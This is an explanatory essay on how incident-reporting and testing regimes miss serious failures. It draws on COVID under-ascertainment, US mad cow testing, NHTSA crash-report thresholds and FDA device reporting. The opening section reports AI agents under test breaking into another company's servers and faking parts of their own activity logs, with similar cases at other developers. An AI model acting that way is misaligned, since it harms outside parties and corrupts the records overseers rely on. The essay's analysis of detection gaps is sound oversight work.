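# How AI incident reporting and evaluation can be designed so that serious failures do not surface

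## What decides whether a serious failure comes to light?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to a hearing transcript from the news outlet CalMatters.

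On the office's reading, the law worked as written. Snow added that the public had learned of the break-in, and of similar ones by AI systems at Anthropic and Meta, through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since no reporting law can cover everything. But a testing or reporting regime (the rules, people and instruments through which a company or a government learns that something has gone wrong) can work exactly as designed and still miss the failures that matter most. Epidemiologists have long known this about their own regimes and have quantified it.

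### The chain from failure to action

A failure that leads to a repair goes through six steps. It happens, and it leaves a trace, such as a log entry or a patient's fever. Someone looks at the trace and recognises it as a sign of failure rather than ordinary noise. That person reports it, either because a rule requires it or by choice, and whoever receives the report acts on it.

A failure can be lost at any step after the first. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which damages the trace. Accurate logs may also go unread. Recognising a failure is hard even where monitoring is automatic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not the automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents, and that figure covers only the incidents that somebody caught. A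 failure can also be lost at the last step. Snow told the legislators that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the break-in, but the remedy did not come in time.

The chance that a failure reaches someone who could act on it is the product of the steps in between:

sensitivity = P(trace) × P(look, given a trace) × P(recognise, given a look) × P(report, given recognition)

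Sensitivity is the probability that a test or regime detects a real failure. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines it in its guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems as the proportion of disease cases that the system detects. Under-detection is the share of real failures that the regime does not detect, so if sensitivity is 6%, under-detection is 94%.

Suppose that each of the four steps works half the time. No single step looks alarming, but only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, of failures come to light. If three steps instead work 95% of the time and the fourth only 5%, sensitivity is about 4%. Perfecting the three good steps would raise it only to 5%, while doubling the success rate of the bad one would raise it to nearly 9%. Sensitivity can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so when one step is this weak, money spent on the others is mostly wasted.

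A real chain looks much like the first example. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated what share of infections got past each step from the start of the pandemic to 23 May 2020. The last column of the table starts with 1,000 infections and multiplies by their average share at each step.

| Step in Toronto | Place in the chain | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 |
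|---|---|---|---|
| The infected person has symptoms | Trace | 83% | 834 |
| The symptoms and circumstances meet the criteria for a test | Look | 43% | 362 |
| The person seeks care | Look | 37% | 132 |
| The person gets a test | Look | 70% | 92 |
| The test detects the virus | Recognise | 79% | 73 |
| The result reaches the public health office | Report | 80% | 58 |

More than a third of cases get through even the worst step, but only about 6% get through all of them. Desta and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times to account for the uncertainty in each step, and estimated 18 infections for each reported case, with a range from 12 to 29.

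The estimate of 18 depends most on the share of care-seekers who got a test, which is also the figure with the poorest data. A survey of Toronto residents put it at roughly 20%. Desta and colleagues thought this too low and used it as the bottom of a range whose most likely value, 75%, came from the 2009 influenza pandemic. With 17%, the survey's value for the whole period, the same calculation would mean that about one case in 70 was reported. Blood surveys, an independent check, gave a ratio of 11, with a range from 2 to 47. It is safe to say that the regime missed most infections, but the exact multiple is much less certain.

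Severe infections are more likely to be detected than mild ones. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated that about 39 *Salmonella* infections occur for every one that a laboratory confirms. The ratio is only 1.5 for *Salmonella* infections bad enough to put the patient in hospital, and 1.7 for invasive listeriosis, a rare and dangerous infection. Part of the contrast comes from assumptions (that 90% of people with invasive listeriosis seek care, and that all of those give a specimen), but these are sensible because people that ill go to a doctor.

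Serious failures come to light on their own only where their severity makes them conspicuous to someone with a reason to speak up. A company can suffer a serious intrusion without noticing it. Snow said the AI break-ins harmed businesses that "had no idea that this was happening".

The same failure can also come to light by more than one route, which makes it much more likely to surface. Two independent routes that each catch half of all failures will together catch three quarters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how this works for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. One central system supplies most reports, at least ten others contribute, and an estimated 91% of collisions are recorded. The gain depends on the routes being independent. If a company's monitoring team and its outside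 auditor both work from the same log, both will miss any failure the log leaves out.

### Waiting for reports and going out to look

Some regimes wait for others to notice and report failures, which is called passive surveillance. In NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, for example, pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants voluntarily submit confidential accounts. NASA does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Other regimes use active surveillance, looking for failures themselves through testing, sampling or inspection. In the United States, the FoodNet network does this for foodborne infections at ten sites that cover about 15% of the population.

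Passive regimes are cheaper and not always worse. The American register of listeriosis is passive, yet Scallan Walter and colleagues assumed that it receives every diagnosed case, because the disease is so severe and because FoodNet's sites report similar rates. Passive regimes do badly at the start of the reporting chain, where a patient has to contact a doctor. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* separates patients who never contact a doctor from those who do but whose doctor misdiagnoses them or fails to report the case. Better forms and stricter reporting duties can recover cases in the second group, but someone has to go and look for patients in the first.

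Both kinds of regime must also decide how bad an event has to be before it counts. Wei and Heim use "incident" for any event that caused harm or could have done. An event that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss. Aviation safety relies heavily on near misses. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that accidents are rare, the crew may not survive them, and survivors have strong reasons not to admit an error. Near misses are common, and the people involved are alive to describe them. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. It is also unclear which events such a system should include. The July break-in clearly harmed Hugging Face, but a regulator who counts deaths would consider it at most a near miss.

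### Evaluations and incident reports

AI has a version of each approach. An evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, is a form of active surveillance. Evaluators give the system tasks under controlled conditions, such as attacking a simulated computer network, and record what it does. The developer runs most of these tests itself, usually before release, and sometimes gives outside testers access. The results go first to the developer, which decides whether to release the model and how much to publish. Some results also go outside the company. Snow said that his office can receive quarterly summaries of large developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk.

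Incident reports describe events that have already happened, and Wei and Heim list users, victims, companies, their employees and outside organisations among those who might file them. Reports may go to a government agency or to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. California's portal takes confidential reports from developers and the public. Nearly all incident reporting is passive surveillance, so how many failures it detects depends on whether the people who know about them report them. Wei and Heim argue that the system's purpose matters here, because people need to volunteer their mistakes for a system meant for learning to work, but may be fined for them under one meant for accountability. Few systems try to do both, and Wei and Heim suggest keeping the two separate.

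Evaluations and incident reports are supposed to complement each other. According to Sidhu and colleagues, evaluations test for failures that somebody anticipated, while incident reports pick up unanticipated ones once the system is in use. The July break-in doesn't fit this division well. It happened during an evaluation, before release, so a reporting scheme built around deployed products would not cover it. Yet it was a real intrusion into another company's servers, not a test result. Both instruments can miss failures in internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, including training and testing. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.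 In the chain, this duty to look for incidents comes before any duty to report them.

### What a count can and cannot tell

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number. An answer of "none" would have been equally consistent with no serious failures that year and with failures that fell below the threshold, went unnoticed, or were noticed by developers who did not disclose them. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

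The difficulty is easy to state as a formula. The number of reports that a regime can expect is

count = exposure × failure rate × sensitivity

Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. The National Academies explain in *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) that aviation analysts typically measure it in departures or flight hours. A count of failures is hard to interpret without it, since ten failures in ten thousand uses is a rate a thousand times higher than ten in ten million. Sensitivity, the share of failures that a reporting regime catches, matters just as much. Five reports could mean about ten failures if the regime catches half of them, or about 500 if it catches one in a hundred, and someone who sees only the reports cannot tell which.

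A rising count is no easier to read. In Toronto the estimated number of infections behind each reported case fell from 28 in the first weeks to 20 and then to 14, chiefly because the province of Ontario widened the criteria for a test: a third of people with symptoms met them at the start and 57% by the end. At those ratios 28,000 infections would produce 1,000 reports in the first period and 2,000 in the last. The count doubles and nobody extra has fallen ill. (This is the model's answer. The ratio from the blood surveys moved the opposite way over the same months, from about 5 to about 23, which Desta and colleagues suggest may reflect the way antibodies develop after infection.)

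Something similar may be happening with AI. After OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026, further cases followed from Anthropic and Meta. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Incidents plotted by the date of the news will cluster after July. Some of that may be a real increase, as the systems become more capable and companies use them more, and some of it is people looking harder. The German case also counts towards September's total, although it happened in May.

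According to CDC's guidelines, a reporting system with low sensitivity can still show a trend if its sensitivity stays roughly constant. The guidelines list heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests, and changes in how the system operates as the usual reasons sensitivity changes. Investigators of a suspected outbreak therefore often begin by checking whether one of these explains the rise in cases. For AI in 2026, at least awareness has increased, so a rise or fall in incident numbers deserves little weight on its own.

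A regime that treats every oddity as a failure will catch the real failures but bury them among false alarms, so the highest possible sensitivity is not the right goal. CDC asks evaluators to measure both sensitivity and the share of reported cases that are genuine, because false reports take up investigators' time and can trigger needless interventions. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside AI companies, where staff must sort through large volumes of automated alerts. Too many false alarms weaken the last step of the chain, acting on a report, because a recipient who gets a thousand reports a week will act on few of them.

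### Design and effect

A regime may be built to keep failures out of sight, but far more often it has this effect without anyone wanting it. For example, a law meant to increase disclosure can set a threshold that works against it. SB 53 looks like the unintended kind, at least by its stated purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as an attempt to generate more evidence about AI risks as a basis for later policy. It also says that California still has to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

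Whether a failure was hidden on purpose does not affect the analysis of detection. If an engineer deletes a log to save storage, or a manager deletes it to avoid awkward questions, the probability of a trace is zero in both cases, and so is the probability that later steps bring the failure to light. An analyst can estimate how much a regime misses, and find the step where it loses the most, without knowing what anyone intended. Intent matters for assigning blame and for predicting whether a repair will last. But a finding that a regime misses 94% of failures is not by itself evidence of intent, which has to be established from evidence about who knew what and who stood to gain.

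## How many tests does it take to find a rare failure?

A regime that looks for failures instead of waiting for reports has to decide how many cases to examine. If it examines too few, it will probably miss a rare failure even if every test works perfectly. The minimum number can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its uses. A tester picks a use at random, and if it contains a failure, the test registers it with probability Se, the test's sensitivity. One test then finds a failure with probability p × Se and finds nothing with probability 1 − p·Se. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the next, these chances multiply. After n tests,

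P(nothing found) = (1 − p·Se)^n

Take a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. The table gives the chance that a tester misses it altogether.

| Number of tests | Nothing found, if the test catches every failure | Nothing found, if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. The formula depends only on p·Se, the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the test catches, so a test that catches half of them needs twice as many runs, or 60,000. A product with 100 million uses a day would fail this way 10,000 times a day. It would not be unusual to release the product after 300 tests with no observed failure, but those tests would have had only a 3% chance of revealing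 the problem.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n tests find no failures. Assuming a perfect test, we set the chance of finding nothing to 5% and solve for p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n·p is close to −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The true rate may be far lower than the bound.

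If a test detects only a fraction Se of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests rises to 3/(n·Se). The bound also rises if the tests find failures, because the 3 is replaced by about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

### Tests that repeat each other

The n in the formula counts independent tests. If 300 tests of an AI model consist of 30 situations, each worded ten ways, and the wording never changes the outcome, then n is 30 and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%.

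Most near-duplicates are less alike than that. A standard correction for samples that come in clusters of m is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. It follows from the variance of an average: every pair of results in a cluster adds a shared part, ρ times the variance of a single result, and a cluster of m has m(m − 1) such ordered pairs. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the bound is 5.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts them to 158. (The correction describes averages, so for a run with no failures at all it is only a rough guide.)

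Repeating a test can be useful. If a failure appears in only half of the attempts at a given situation, five attempts will reveal it 97% of the time. Repetition raises Se for that one situation but adds no new situations, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating tests and covering more situations.

### Looking where failures are likely

A tester who knows where failures concentrate can find them with far fewer tests than random sampling needs. If a group makes up a share s of all uses but contains a share k of the failures, then failures are k/s times as common there as overall, and each test in the group is worth k/s random tests. For example, if 1% of uses account for half of all failures, each test there is worth 50 random ones, so 600 tests are worth 30,000.

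Random sampling is better for finding failures that nobody anticipated, which may lie wholly outside the target group, and for estimating how common a failure is in the whole population. A targeted sample can provide that estimate only by using k/s, so any error in k/s carries over into the estimate. If the tester believes each targeted test is worth 50 random ones when it is worth only 5, a clean record will seem to represent ten times as many random tests as it does. American testing for mad cow disease depends heavily on such a multiplier.

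### Choosing in advance what to detect

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that cattle catch from feed containing the remains of infected animals. People can get a similar disease from infected beef. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has tested cattle for BSE since 1990. In December 2003 it reported its first case, a Canadian-born cow in Washington State. Japan, South Korea and Mexico then banned American beef, as the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit recounts in *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008).

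No sample can prove that a disease is absent. Veterinary planners therefore choose a design prevalence, the lowest rate of infection that the programme must detect, usually with 95% confidence. For BSE (mad cow disease), the international standard of the time was one case per 100,000 adult cattle. USDA chose one per million, which requires 3 million random samples by the rule of three. Its animal health agency, APHIS, uses the same figure in *Sample Size Estimate for BSE Ongoing Surveillance* (2006). The country had about 42 million adult cattle, so one per million means 42 infected animals. Planners who choose a design prevalence are deciding how many failures may remain when the tests find none.

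Random sampling could not have worked here. Symptoms appear on average about five years after infection, and the test, which needs brain tissue from a dead animal, works only from two or three months before then. An infected but healthy-looking cow picked at random during those five years would test positive perhaps 4% of the time. With Se at 4%, the formula gives 75 million random tests, more than the number of adult cattle in the country.

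USDA instead tests cattle that are sick, unable to stand or already dead. Infection is more common among them, and the test is more likely to detect it, so p and Se are both higher. A statistical model called BSurvE gives each sample points based on the animal's age and condition, with one point equivalent to one random sample. Over the seven years to March 2006, APHIS counted 735,213 samples worth 6,745,010 points, an average of about nine points each.

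### Two positives in 788,000 samples

After the Washington case, USDA expanded its testing programme. From June 2004 to August 2006 it collected 787,711 samples, according to USDA's *BSE Surveillance Information Center*, and found two infected cows, one in Texas and one in Alabama. Farm and Dairy reported in *Testing for mad cow disease cut back* that this testing cost $157.8 million. USDA estimated that between four and seven of the 42 million adult cattle were infected, and cut testing to about 40,000 animals a year.

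The formula broadly supports the low estimate. With two positives, the upper bound is 6.3 divided by 6.745 million points, or 0.93 per million. That is at most 39 infected cattle, which only just meets the design prevalence. In a draft analysis, APHIS had left out the Washington cow because it came from Canada. USDA's inspector general objected in its second audit, *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Surveillance Program* (2006), partly because APHIS had not excluded other imported cattle from the population it tested. Counting that cow as a third positive raises the bound to 1.15 per million, or 48 cattle. The difference is small in practice, but the higher bound no longer meets the design prevalence USDA had set.

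More seriously, the samples may not have deserved their points. USDA's original plan of March 2004 assumed that every infected animal belonged to a high-risk group of 446,000, about 1% of the herd, so one targeted test would be worth about 100 random ones. In the auditors' example, five animals in that group are infected and the programme tests 268,500 of the group at random. Each infected animal then has a 40% chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all five is only 1%.

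In fact, the programme accepted any dead adult cow, whatever it had died of. The USDA Office of Inspector General put the real target group at about 1.5 million over 18 months. If the same 268,500 tests were spread over that group, they would miss all five infected animals 37% of the time. APHIS tested far more animals than planned, which made up much of the difference, and BSurvE later replaced the factor of 100 with much smaller weights.

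The weights still depended on good records, and the records were poor. For 87% of the targeted animals sampled up to May 2005, the only clinical sign on file was "dead-unknown cause". APHIS also entered every animal recorded as "5 years or more" as five years old, the age that earns the most points. The auditors calculated that the way APHIS converted ages added more than 300,000 points just for cattle with clinical signs, over a tenth of the 3 million that the design prevalence requires.

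The sample was also voluntary, and it missed some of the most informative animals. At two slaughter plants, staff turned away sick and collapsed cattle before they reached the area where federal inspectors had authority. Neither of the agencies involved had a way to ensure that these animals reached a collection point. Laboratories in six states sent on only 94 of 146 cattle that had tested negative for rabies, which were of special interest because their symptoms were still unexplained. Most of the missing 52 were young, so their absence probably mattered less than it seems to. The Midwest supplied 55% of the tests on cattle that had collapsed on farms but had only a third of the country's collapsed cattle.

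Consumers Union (2006) concluded from the audit that USDA might be missing cases. That is fair, but any programme of this kind misses cases, and the errors would have to be large to hide a big epidemic. Even if targeting had added nothing and each sample had counted as only one random sample, two positives in 735,213 would put the upper bound on prevalence at one in 117,000, or about 360 cattle, excluding those at too early a stage for the test to detect.

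The Texas cow shows how a single test result can mislead. In November 2004 its sample reacted strongly in six rapid tests, three at a contract laboratory and three at USDA's own. The confirmatory test came back negative, and USDA declared the animal free of BSE. USDA scientists recommended further tests, but officials at headquarters refused because staff had followed the protocol and more testing might undermine confidence in it. The inspector general asked for another kind of test, which came back positive, and a British reference laboratory confirmed the infection.

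Without that intervention, the programme would have missed a real case, and its statistical claim would have looked stronger. With one positive instead of two, it would have needed about 4.7 million points instead of 6.3 million to claim "less than one per million".

### The company that wanted to test everything

Creekstone Farms, a Kansas beef producer, said the export bans were costing it $200,000 a day. It decided to test all of the roughly 300,000 cattle it slaughtered each year, built a laboratory and sent staff to France for training. In 2004 USDA refused to let Creekstone buy the test kits. USDA argued that most American cattle go to slaughter before they are 24 months old, when the test can rarely detect an infection, so testing them would mislead consumers.

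USDA was right about the value of the results. At one infection per million, a company testing 300,000 cattle a year would have an infected animal in only about one year in four, and even a perfect test would find nothing in the other three. With Se close to zero, as it is for cattle this young, the company would report a clean year almost regardless of whether any of its cattle were infected. Even with that many tests, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the cattle were free of BSE.

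That is a clearer reason to distrust the results than to ban the tests. In *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2007), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the company. He reasoned that testing dead animals for an incurable disease could not be part of their "treatment", the basis of USDA's authority. The appeals court reversed him in August 2008 and sent a remaining claim back to the lower court. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *USDA Can Block “Mad Cow” Testing*, the dissent stressed that Creekstone only wanted to offer foreign buyers the level of testing they had at home. Larger meat packers opposed the plan, as Dairy Herd Management noted in *Court rules USDA can block BSE testing*.

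The ban also kept all BSE testing in government-approved laboratories. Private tests of young cattle would have added little, but the case of the Texas cow is a good reason to have a second laboratory test older and sicker cattle.

### What Europe found when it looked

Several European countries had no known native cases of BSE (mad cow disease) until they began rapid testing, largely because few people had looked in the right place. Germany and Spain found their first cases in late 2000 and Italy in early 2001, and the European Union has required testing since 2001.

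The comparison with the United States is only partly fair. After nearly 788,000 American tests, an epidemic like the British one, with its many thousands of cases, would have shown up even in a badly drawn sample. That greatly weakens the objection, available to critics before 2004, that America had found no native cases because it had tested so little. Europe still had more control over which animals were tested. The American auditors pointed out that USDA was less able to ensure that its samples represented the herd because its programme was voluntary.

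Scotland tests every animal over four years old that dies on a farm. In August 2026 this testing found a case of classical BSE, the kind that spreads through feed, according to the Scottish Government's *BSE* (2026). Vet Times, in *Classical BSE case confirmed on Dumfries and Galloway farm* (2026), called it probably the first in the United Kingdom since the country's official risk status became "negligible" in 2025. When a programme tests every member of a group, it can't miss a case in that group by running too few tests, but it can still miss one if the test isn't sensitive enough.

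### Does the department's reply hold up?

USDA defends its testing by saying that it monitors for a rise in prevalence rather than trying to find every case, targets the animals most likely to be infected, and exceeds international standards. It adds that consumers' protection comes from the feed ban and the removal of brains, spinal cords and other risky tissue at slaughter. These arguments are reasonable, and USDA is right that testing high-risk animals is more efficient than testing at random.

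Its claim to have sampled at ten times the international standard is correct for the design prevalence, which was one per million compared with the standard's one per 100,000, but not for the number of samples. APHIS calculated that about 10,500 samples a year would have met the standard, so 40,000 is about four times as many.

The reply does not mention that the programme could be slow to detect a rise in prevalence. The 2006 plan aimed for about 429,000 points a year, enough to reach 3 million in seven years. If prevalence rose to one per 100,000, the programme would have a 99% chance of finding a case within a year. If it rose only to one per million, the chance would be 35% in any one year and would reach 95% only after seven years. If there were only the four to seven infected cattle that USDA believed existed, the chance of finding one would be 4% to 7% a year.

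All these figures depend on the points. If the animals were counted as random samples, testing 40,000 a year for seven years would detect the disease at a prevalence of about one in 93,000, or 450 cattle in the herd. This calculation understates what the testing can detect, because sick cattle are more likely to carry the disease, but it shows that the last factor of ten in sensitivity comes from the model.

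APHIS's *National Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy Surveillance Plan* (2024) lists seven American cases from 2003 to 2023, four of them after the cut. Four cases in the roughly 30 million points collected since the cut correspond to five or six infected cattle in the herd, which is within USDA's range. But this check uses the same point system, so if the points are too generous, both estimates are too low. The points may be too generous because BSurvE takes its incubation periods from the British epidemic, where classical BSE peaked in cattle four or five years old. All the American cases except the Washington cow were atypical BSE, which seems to arise spontaneously and mostly affects cattle aged eight or older.

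USDA cut its samples again in 2016, to 25,000 a year. The 2024 plan lowers the minimum to 17,000 over five years and requires 381,000 points a year. Samples from sick or dead cattle with a recorded medical history average 472 points, so about 800 would meet the points target, but the plan keeps the minimum at 17,000 because laboratories need that many to stay in practice.

APHIS's *BSE Surveillance Program* (2026) reports that 1,684 samples earned 46,295 points in March 2026, while 1,976 samples earned only 26,211 in May. Under the model, the programme therefore achieved more surveillance in March with fewer tests. This efficiency means that the result now depends on a few hundred animals a year, and on whether someone noticed and recorded their symptoms.

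## Which failures do reporting thresholds leave out?

Even when someone finds a failure, the rules may not require them to report it. A reporting threshold defines which events must be reported, based on their severity or type. Reporting any other failure is voluntary.

Every reporting threshold excludes some events by design. This does harm when the excluded events have the same causes as the serious failures above the threshold. American rules on self-driving car crashes show several ways this can happen, and a recent amendment makes it possible to see which crashes fell below the threshold.

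### What the 2025 amendment dropped

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies to report crashes involving two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Before the order, NHTSA's sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order covers a crash if the system was active at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

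The table compares the triggers in NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) with those in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Event | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
| Crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 1 day, for almost any involvement | Report within 5 days, only if a vehicle struck the person |
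| Air bag opens | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Tow-away | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days for automated driving, none for driver assistance |
| Any other automated-driving crash | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Any other driver-assistance crash | No report | No report |
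| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No confirmation |

The most serious crashes that manufacturers no longer have to report at all are probably driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle is towed but no air bag opens, nobody goes to hospital and no pedestrian or cyclist is injured. Manufacturers also no longer have to report minor collisions in which another vehicle hits an automated one, if the damage is likely to stay within $1,000. The same is true of some crashes that involve a cyclist who is not hit. If a car on driver assistance swerves around a cyclist and scrapes a parked van, the 2023 version required a report within a day. The 2025 version requires one only if an air bag opens or someone goes to hospital.

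NHTSA defended the new triggers in May 2026 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). After reviewing thousands of reports, it believes that "fender benders" are less likely to yield useful information, and it wanted to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary one. That reasoning is plausible, because regulators learn little about a robotaxi when a distracted driver rolls into it at a red light.

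The argument does not explain why companies no longer have to report tow-away crashes involving driver assistance, since a car that needs towing usually has more than minor damage. NHTSA still requires these reports for automated driving because those systems have more control over the vehicle and need closer oversight. That is a good reason to watch automated driving closely, but a weak one to collect fewer reports about driver assistance, which NHTSA says have informed numerous investigations. A better test of the new triggers would be to count how many past investigations began with a report that companies no longer have to file.

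NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Much of the drop comes from ending duplicate reports and monthly confirmations, so it does not measure how many crashes will no longer be reported. The confirmations let NHTSA distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had forgotten to file, though they could not reveal a crash that the company had missed.

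### Waiting for harm

A reporting rule can apply at several stages before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim distinguish between hazards (flaws in the system), situations that expose those flaws, near misses, and harm events. For example, a weak firing mechanism in a surgical stapler is a hazard, and the situation arises when a surgeon uses the stapler. If it misfires but the surgeon closes the vessel in time, that is a near miss.

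NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies only after a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses, or cases where the automation prevented a crash, because this would increase the reporting burden. The introduction to the 2023 version said that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur", but NHTSA left that sentence out of the 2025 version.

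If failures are reportable only when they cause harm, a defect that rarely causes harm can go unreported through many failures. Suppose a defect makes a car brake too late, and one late stop in 100 ends in a crash. If only crashes are reportable, there is a 37% chance that 100 late stops produce no report, and a 5% chance that 300 produce none. If near misses are also reportable, the first late stop could produce a report, provided someone recognises it.

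The International Health Regulations, under which countries notify the World Health Organization of disease outbreaks, avoid this fault for a few diseases. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people. A government does not have to wait for deaths or decide whether the outbreak is serious enough to report.

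Gomez and colleagues argue that such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a country that finds a smallpox case may not know whom the patient infected abroad. But the list can only name dangers that people already know about, and a country still has to diagnose the first case before it can report it.

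### Small harms that never add up

Most thresholds apply to one event at a time. Suppose a software fault makes robotaxis stop abruptly, and other cars bump into them at low speed, causing $800 of damage each time. The 2025 order doesn't require a report for any of these crashes, even if there are 200 of them and the damage totals $160,000.

NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. It relies on the more severe crashes of this kind, consumer complaints and news reports to alert it to problems. It also does not collect mileage with the reports, and although it can ask for mileage in an investigation, it first needs a reason to open one.

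Medical-device reporting in the United States had a related fault. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into one report. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes single reports with up to 1,175 injuries in an attached spreadsheet. Anyone counting reports in the public database would count each of these as one injury, and a request for the details could take two years. Because claims in lawsuits are unproven, these injuries should be labeled separately, but the database should still show how many were alleged.

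By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT failures at financial firms, requires firms to add up related incidents that have the same root cause, according to Gomez and colleagues. One of its thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. If a faulty update causes eight outages that each affect 15,000 different clients, no single outage reaches that threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients.

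This works only if firms record incidents that are too small to report and investigate them well enough to find the common cause. It is less useful for a steady stream of small harms with many causes. For those, Gomez and colleagues point to financial firms, which monitor fraud by comparing losses with a baseline and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. Such a comparison needs a measure of exposure, which the crash reports lack.

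### A duty that begins with knowledge

Under the crash-reporting order, the five-day deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include lawsuits, news stories and unverified allegations. This is a strength of the order, because a company cannot delay its report by waiting for proof. But the deadline does not start if the company never receives notice of the crash.

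Ford was slow to learn of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its hands-free driver-assistance system. It learned of one in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford used data sent by its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data programmes to report crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the programmes did not transmit basic signs of a crash, such as a deployed air bag.

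A company in this position can meet the five-day deadline and still leave the regulator uninformed for weeks. Both crashes came to light because people died, and deaths bring police, journalists and investigators. A crash that only sets off an air bag attracts much less attention, so the manufacturer may never hear of it. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists inadequate manufacturer awareness of crashes among the safety issues.

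Consumer Reports argues that any company with the technical means to receive data from its cars should have to look for crashes and report them. NHTSA kept its definition, replying that notice can come from any source and that it checks police reports, news reports and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Those checks work best for conspicuous crashes. The present rule also makes comparisons between manufacturers misleading, because those that collect little data will report fewer crashes and may look safer.

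### A million reports outside the public database

The FDA publishes individual reports of medical device failures in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of danger. From the late 1990s, its alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send certain reports elsewhere.

The programme began as a response to the volume of reports. After scandals over under-reporting, Congress allowed criminal penalties for device companies, and a team of about 15 reviewers began receiving thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, told Kaiser Health News that reading so many similar reports one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies with an exemption send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, so that reviewers could quickly spot new problems or sudden increases. Reports of deaths still had to go into MAUDE.

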